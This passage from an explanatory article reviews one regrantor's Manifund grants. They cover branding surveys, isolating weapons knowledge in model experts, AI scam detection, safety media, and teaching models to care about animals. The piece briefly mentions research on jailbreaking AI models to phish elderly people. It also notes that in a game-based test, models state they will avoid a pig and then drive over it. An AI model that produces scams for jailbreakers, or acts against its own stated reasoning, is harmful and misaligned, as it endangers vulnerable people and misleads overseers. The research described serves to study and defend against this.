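Abramovitch's last grant of 2023, for $16,650, has the best-documented results of the five. David Moss's team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wanted to test how the public responds to terms such as "effective altruism", "longtermism" and "existential risk". Members of the effective altruism movement had argued for years about which terms to use, mostly without data. Moss explained in Manifund's *Experiments to test EA / longtermist framings and branding* that many organisations would find such studies slightly useful, but no single one would find them useful enough to pay for.

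Abramovitch found it hard to believe that nobody had done this already. Abramovitch did not know the team and relied on recommendations, especially a strong one from Peter Wildeford, who preferred the project to another Abramovitch was considering. Wildeford was not neutral, since he ran the team, and he said so when he donated his own money to the project. Abramovitch gave the project the rest of their balance, but worried that people would treat the results as too conclusive.

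David Moss's Manifund profile shows a withdrawal of $26,760, of which Abramovitch's grant would be about three-fifths. Open Philanthropy then covered the remaining funding gap. Rethink Priorities said that Open Philanthropy had found the project on Manifund, so the public listing, at least, helped the project get funded.

The team published three pilot studies. In one, about 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each described in either a moderate or a more controversial way. The wording changed ratings a lot for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but hardly at all for climate change or pandemics. In another, about 2,100 Americans saw a term, a description of it, or both. Longtermism did badly in every version, and people chose it most often as their least favourite.

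In the last study, about 1,200 British adults saw names with descriptions and rated them from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). The team also estimated how often a person would rate AI safety above each alternative:

| Idea | Average rating | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI safety | 6.00 | n/a |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
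| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Even longtermism scored above the neutral point of 4, so the British respondents were lukewarm rather than hostile. The team had tested only one description of it, which mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", and a different one might have scored higher. The samples were also too small to detect modest differences. The researchers asked readers not to change their views too much until the team had run larger studies. Abramovitch had raised much the same concern.

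Abramovitch was right that the movement needed data. The team set up six markets on Manifold, a prediction site, before revealing the results, and the traders got four of them wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety.

Moss's team later tested wording for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main website. Slogans containing "do good better", a phrase long associated with effective altruism, did consistently worse than those without it, and the result held in a second study. In May 2025 Moss reported that the research had influenced changes to the website's landing page.

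## The grants of 2025 and 2026, a refusal and the Falcon Fund

Abramovitch resumed grantmaking in May 2025 and spread the money more widely. About three-quarters of the 2023 money had gone to technical research. In 2025 and 2026, four media projects received $40,000, two research projects $34,110, a group working on AI and animals $20,000, and a study of AI safety content $5,000.

### Hazardous knowledge and AI scams

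The largest of these grants, $24,110 in December 2025, went to Krishna Patel, a former Apple engineer on Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers. Patel wanted to confine knowledge about weapons of mass destruction to separate parts of a language model, so that a developer could switch those parts off for most users. She worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each piece of text. Her method steers what the model learns about a hazardous subject into designated experts during training.

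Patel had already tried this with medical knowledge, according to Manifund's *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*. Removing the model's medical experts greatly reduced its medical ability and barely affected its other abilities. She thought the most likely failure was that more complex subjects would not separate as cleanly.

Abramovitch decided to fund the project after a 45-minute call in which Patel explained clearly what she was doing and how she would measure it. He had once spoken to her mentor, Alec Radford, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-2. Abramovitch had no major reservations, gave the project his remaining balance and predicted that the grant would turn out like Bloom's.

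Unlike Bloom, Patel soon had a donor on Manifund who gave far more than Abramovitch. Patel's ledger shows Abramovitch's payment first, then $2,500 each from the regrantors Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen, then $120,890 from outside the regranting programme. These payments met the project's full goal of $150,000, of which Abramovitch supplied 16 percent. His early support may have helped attract the largest donation. By late November 2026 Patel had withdrawn only $23,000, slightly less than Abramovitch had given, although Manifund may have paid some computing bills directly.

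Patel has not posted results on the project's page, but other teams have made progress with the same idea. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a removable module for each of several sensitive subjects. With a module removed, a model performed almost as if it had never been trained on that subject, even after the team tried to retrain it. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, which had not yet used the method in its products. The researchers thanked Patel for useful conversations.

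Methods of this kind require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved hazardous knowledge into new experts in already trained models, then removed those experts. Further training restored some of the knowledge, but much less than it did with the older methods they tested. Abramovitch was probably right that the approach was promising, but the same results make his money look less critical, since better-resourced teams were pursuing it too.

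According to Manifund, Abramovitch gave $10,000 in September 2025 to Fred Heiding, a computer security researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center. Heiding studies how scammers can use AI against older people. Neel Nanda had already given the project about $5,000. After an hour's conversation, Abramovitch was most excited about training a model to detect scam emails. Heiding could test whether such a filter led people to click on fewer scams, and might eventually sell it to email providers.

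Abramovitch expected AI scams to cause billions of dollars of harm. The US Senate Aging Committee (2026) reported that Americans lost $893 million to AI-enabled scams in 2025, out of nearly $21 billion in reported cybercrime losses. The true figure is probably higher, since many victims never report a scam or don't know that AI was involved.

Reuters covered Heiding's research on older victims, and a senator cited it in a formal request for a hearing, according to *Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims*, a post about the work. It is unclear how much Abramovitch's $10,000 contributed to this attention, because Heiding had started the research earlier. The publicity was also about the danger of AI scams and is not evidence of a working filter.

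### Films, videos and journalism

Abramovitch's first grant of the new round was $5,000 for *Making God*, a documentary for the general public about AI risks. Kidd had given the film the same amount the month before. Abramovitch called mass communication about AI "the most high value neglected thing" and hoped the film, though fairly expensive, would bring discussion of these risks from specialist forums to the dinner table.

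The $7,500 grant for videos on free speech in the UK was further from AI safety. Abramovitch argued that free speech helps humanity work out good values, and that Britain still has outsized influence on other countries. He cited about 10,000 arrests a year for non-violent speech. The project's leader, Sam, impressed him in a two-hour conversation, and he was glad to see the team do something more tangible than forecasting research. A video about British policing is many steps removed from a better long-term future, and Abramovitch did not say what result would show that the grant had worked.

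Of his grants, the $20,000 for a YouTube channel on progress studies, which looks at what causes scientific and economic progress, is the hardest to justify from an AI safety budget. The recipient, Justin, was writing scripts for a fast-growing AI safety channel. Abramovitch's first concern was that the grant would take him away from that work, but he reasoned that people should generally work on what they want to. He also worried that the channel might grow slowly and that Justin might do better off camera. He left the section for points in favour blank on the published form. No other regrantor contributed, so this grant may have made more difference than most, but part of its effect could be that AI safety lost some of Justin's work.

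Abramovitch granted $7,500 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI. He wanted much more press coverage of AI and thought Tarbell had done the best job so far. He had spoken to its head, Cillian, for about an hour and a half, and took a donation from Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn as a strong endorsement. He worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and hadn't been very cost-effective, though he said he had done few calculations. He also disliked its matching campaign and its efforts to raise money from donors other than Open Philanthropy, which he compared to a tragedy of the commons. Abramovitch wrote this in autumn 2025, but Manifund dates the payment to June 2026, the same month as gifts of about $10,000 each from Kidd and Hobbhahn.

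### The TikTok channel

In summer 2025, Michael Trazzi asked Manifund's donors for $2,000 a week to support the short clips about AI safety he was posting on TikTok. He had made a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and wanted the clips to reach ten million people. Abramovitch saw that people he respected had donated, but he declined to and explained why in the comments.

Abramovitch asked whether posting one to three clips a day was full-time work worth a six-figure salary. He also asked whether Trazzi, if he believed in the cause, would stop after six weeks when the $12,400 raised so far ran out. Trazzi had evidently justified the rate by what a machine learning engineer earns in France. Abramovitch replied that people often exaggerate what they could earn elsewhere, and that non-profit work need not pay the most a person could earn. He suspected that Trazzi wanted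 to make up for being underpaid for the documentary. If so, he would rather consider paying for the documentary retroactively.

Abramovitch was unsure how much good the channel did per dollar. He was much more confident about what it would cost to reproduce, and thought that students, or effective altruists in poorer countries, could achieve the same for a quarter or a fifth of the price. Trazzi objected that the work took skill and that replacements would need time to build an audience. Abramovitch agreed that building an audience would take time, but still thought an average effective altruist interested in the subject could learn the job.

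Chen, who supported the channel, liked how responsive Trazzi was. Abramovitch agreed, and told Chen that several views of the project were reasonable. He also apologised to Trazzi for singling him out for a complaint that Abramovitch had about many AI safety projects, and said he wasn't telling others to withhold their money. Nanda gave about $8,000, Chen $2,000 and Kidd $1,000.

Nobody appears to have tested the cheaper alternative. A replacement at a quarter of the price would need only a quarter of Trazzi's audience to match him per dollar, which seems achievable for someone competent. But a small difference in skill or luck could matter a lot, because a few clips bring in much of a channel's audience. Trazzi's most-watched clip had 1.4 million views. He later moved on to organising protests such as Stop the AI Race. In 2026 Manifund listed him among the people it would be excited to have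 as regrantors.

### Rating the video makers

Abramovitch had told Trazzi that he would investigate impact per dollar. In September 2025 he and Chen published a first attempt, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which they had planned before the TikTok dispute. In it, Abramovitch complained that AI safety funders rarely publish cost-effectiveness estimates, whereas global health charities routinely do. He wanted a common unit that would eventually let donors compare videos with research or lobbying.

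His unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Audience quality is 1 for a random person and higher for influential people or those who might join the field. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, a well-known YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Abramovitch then divided the result by the cost, which included the value of unpaid time, minus any revenue. When creators did not send their own viewing figures, he generally assumed people watched a third of each video.

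By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. Abramovitch concluded that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or short clips, though he later called this a very weak claim.

Several creators disagreed with their scores, mostly in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the study. Trazzi said Abramovitch had underestimated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten and had refused his offer of help before publication. Abramovitch answered that he had asked for viewing time and received only view counts. He also defended his estimate of Trazzi's costs, which included the weeks Trazzi had worked before any grant. Trazzi eventually accepted a cost of $26,000. At that cost, his 4.15 million viewer-minutes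 work out to about 160 per dollar, compared with 18 in the study.

The quality weights matter just as much. Abramovitch's multiplier of about 0.1 for the channel turns the corrected figure into 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, far below the good channels. Trazzi's multiplier of 1 leaves it at 160, just inside the good channels' range. Trazzi had first proposed a higher multiplier, but halved his fidelity score after a commenter objected. So people can't use the formula to decide whether the TikTok channel was a good use of money unless they agree on how much a TikTok viewer is worth.

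Miles thought the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Part of the gap came from cost, which Miles put at about $300,000 in grants and Abramovitch at $1 million, including unpaid time. The rest is harder to dismiss, because the study had left out Miles's videos for the channel Computerphile, which made up most of his viewing time. Adding them would raise his score about fourfold even with Abramovitch's cost estimate. The host of Doom Debates, which ranked near the bottom, objected that most of a young channel's value lies in its chance of growing. Abramovitch preferred to measure what channels had already achieved, since every creator would predict growth.

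Other readers questioned the use of viewer-minutes as the unit. One argued that the first minute someone watches matters much more than the hundredth, and recalculated the table by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok channel first with 217, ahead of the runner-up's 36. Another compared viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, suggested surveying people before and after they see the material. Surveys would better measure what donors want to know, but they would cost more than downloading view counts.

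Abramovitch did this study unpaid. He also granted $5,000 to "Measuring the Epistemic Cost-Effectiveness of AI Safety Content", a separate project that seems to address the same question. Prakrat Agrawal, who gave it $10, identifies the person behind it only as Aditya, a former co-founder. Abramovitch gives no reason for the grant on his profile.

### Teaching AI systems to care about animals

In November 2025 Abramovitch gave $20,000 to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which tries to make AI systems care about animals and other nonhumans. He could hardly imagine a good future in which AI did not value all sentient life. He disclosed that he sat on CaML's board and had helped its co-founder Miles Tidmarsh write the application. This is a much more serious conflict of interest than the possible consulting job he disclosed with Timaeus, because he was acting for both the applicant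 and the funder. Kidd gave $10,000 that month, which provided some outside support. By late November 2026 the project had received $57,000 through Manifund, 35 percent of it from Abramovitch.

CaML also fits the purpose of the money better than the shrimp charity did. In Manifund's *CaML AGI alignment to nonhumans*, the group argued that an AI that learns to disregard animals might come to disregard any powerless being, including humans.

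CaML works mainly on midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion towards animals and tested it with 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions. They reported that it scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on example instructions and answers. The effect extended to concern for humans and survived later training better than the other model's, without making the model less safe or capable. CaML has also launched a public leaderboard that ranks models on nonhuman welfare.

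These are good results for a small budget, but CaML wrote both the test and the training documents, and a model can express compassion in its reasoning without acting on it. Jasmine Brazilek, CaML's other co-founder, has acknowledged this second problem, saying that in HarvestBench, a game-based test, many models write that they should avoid a pig and then drive over it.

### The Falcon Fund

In April 2026 Manifund launched the Falcon Fund, run by Abramovitch, to make the same sort of bet on a larger scale. According to Manifund, AI safety funders mostly ignore animals, and animal welfare funders mostly assume the world in ten years will look like today's. The fund would give new projects $25,000 to $150,000, usually within a week. Its wish list included tests of how AI systems treat animals, passages on animal welfare for AI companies to use in their models' guidelines, and a watchdog for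 AI in factory farming. Abramovitch takes no salary, and Manifund keeps 5 percent for running costs.

Manifund hoped to raise $2 million by 15 May. It is unclear how much has come in, but the fund seems to have fallen well short at first. Chen soon reopened the appeal with a lower minimum so that Abramovitch could make a grant. The largest sums donors mention in the comments are an offer of about $10,000 and a donation of $15,000 through another platform.

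The first grant, in June 2026, was $20,000, below the fund's stated range. It went to Sentient Futures, led by Constance Li, to produce midtraining data that AI companies could use to teach models to reason well about animals. Abramovitch thought animal advocates would be better than AI company staff at explaining why animals should be treated well, and he knew of no other funder who would pay for the work. He also thought the data was unlikely to have very large effects at this scale, and that later training might erase them.

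Li commented that her team had originally asked for money for its whole residency programme, which included the data. Manifund's *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation* now describes the award as general support for the residency, so donors can't assume all of it paid for data. Brazilek pointed out that CaML was also part of the effort. Abramovitch had entered "N/A" under conflicts of interest, although he had disclosed his seat on CaML's board seven months earlier. CaML may have received none of the money, but he should probably have mentioned the seat again. The appeal's page shows no later grant.

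Most of the comments on the fund are enthusiastic. One grantee, Wang Wei, praised Abramovitch for quick decisions, unrestricted money and frank criticism of weak proposals. Chen and Kidd made small personal donations, although Chen cares more about AI safety than about animals and described his support partly as a hedge. Li and Brazilek, who both run organisations that Abramovitch has funded, also endorsed the fund at its launch. One sceptical reader asked whether midtraining changes a model's priorities or "just its vocabulary", and suggested testing whether models notice harm to animals in ordinary decisions where avoiding it requires giving something up.

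### Mechanize

In its appeal for the fund, Manifund cited Abramovitch's 2023 grants and his early support for animal charities. It also said that he had "nudged his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize" and offered the company its first investment. Mechanize builds and sells training environments to AI companies. These are simulated tasks in which AI models practise and receive scores. The company has argued that automating all jobs is desirable and that society should speed this up. Later in 2026, Manifund described Abramovitch as a statistician at Mechanize.

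A reader objected to Manifund listing this under Abramovitch's AI safety record, because Mechanize works to make AI more capable and has been sceptical of safety efforts. Abramovitch replied that he would not have included it, but Chen had wanted to. He also denied having nudged Erdil, who was already starting the company. Chen took responsibility for any errors and said the anecdote was about spotting talent. By his revised account, Abramovitch's main contribution was to persuade the founders that a non-profit was the wrong structure.

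Abramovitch defended the investment by saying that Mechanize had no trouble raising money and that his share replaced part of another investor's. He said he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in the previous five months and would have given less without the investment. He also argued that anyone who accepts investing in AI companies should accept investing in their supplier. The critic objected to investing in AI companies, even to donate the profits, and had turned down chances to do it.

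If Abramovitch only displaced another investor, he probably did little to speed up Mechanize, and the money for animals was a real gain. But the investment would then be weak evidence that he can help new organisations get started, which is what Manifund mentioned it to show. His job at Mechanize needs a separate defence, because an employee contributes work as well as money.
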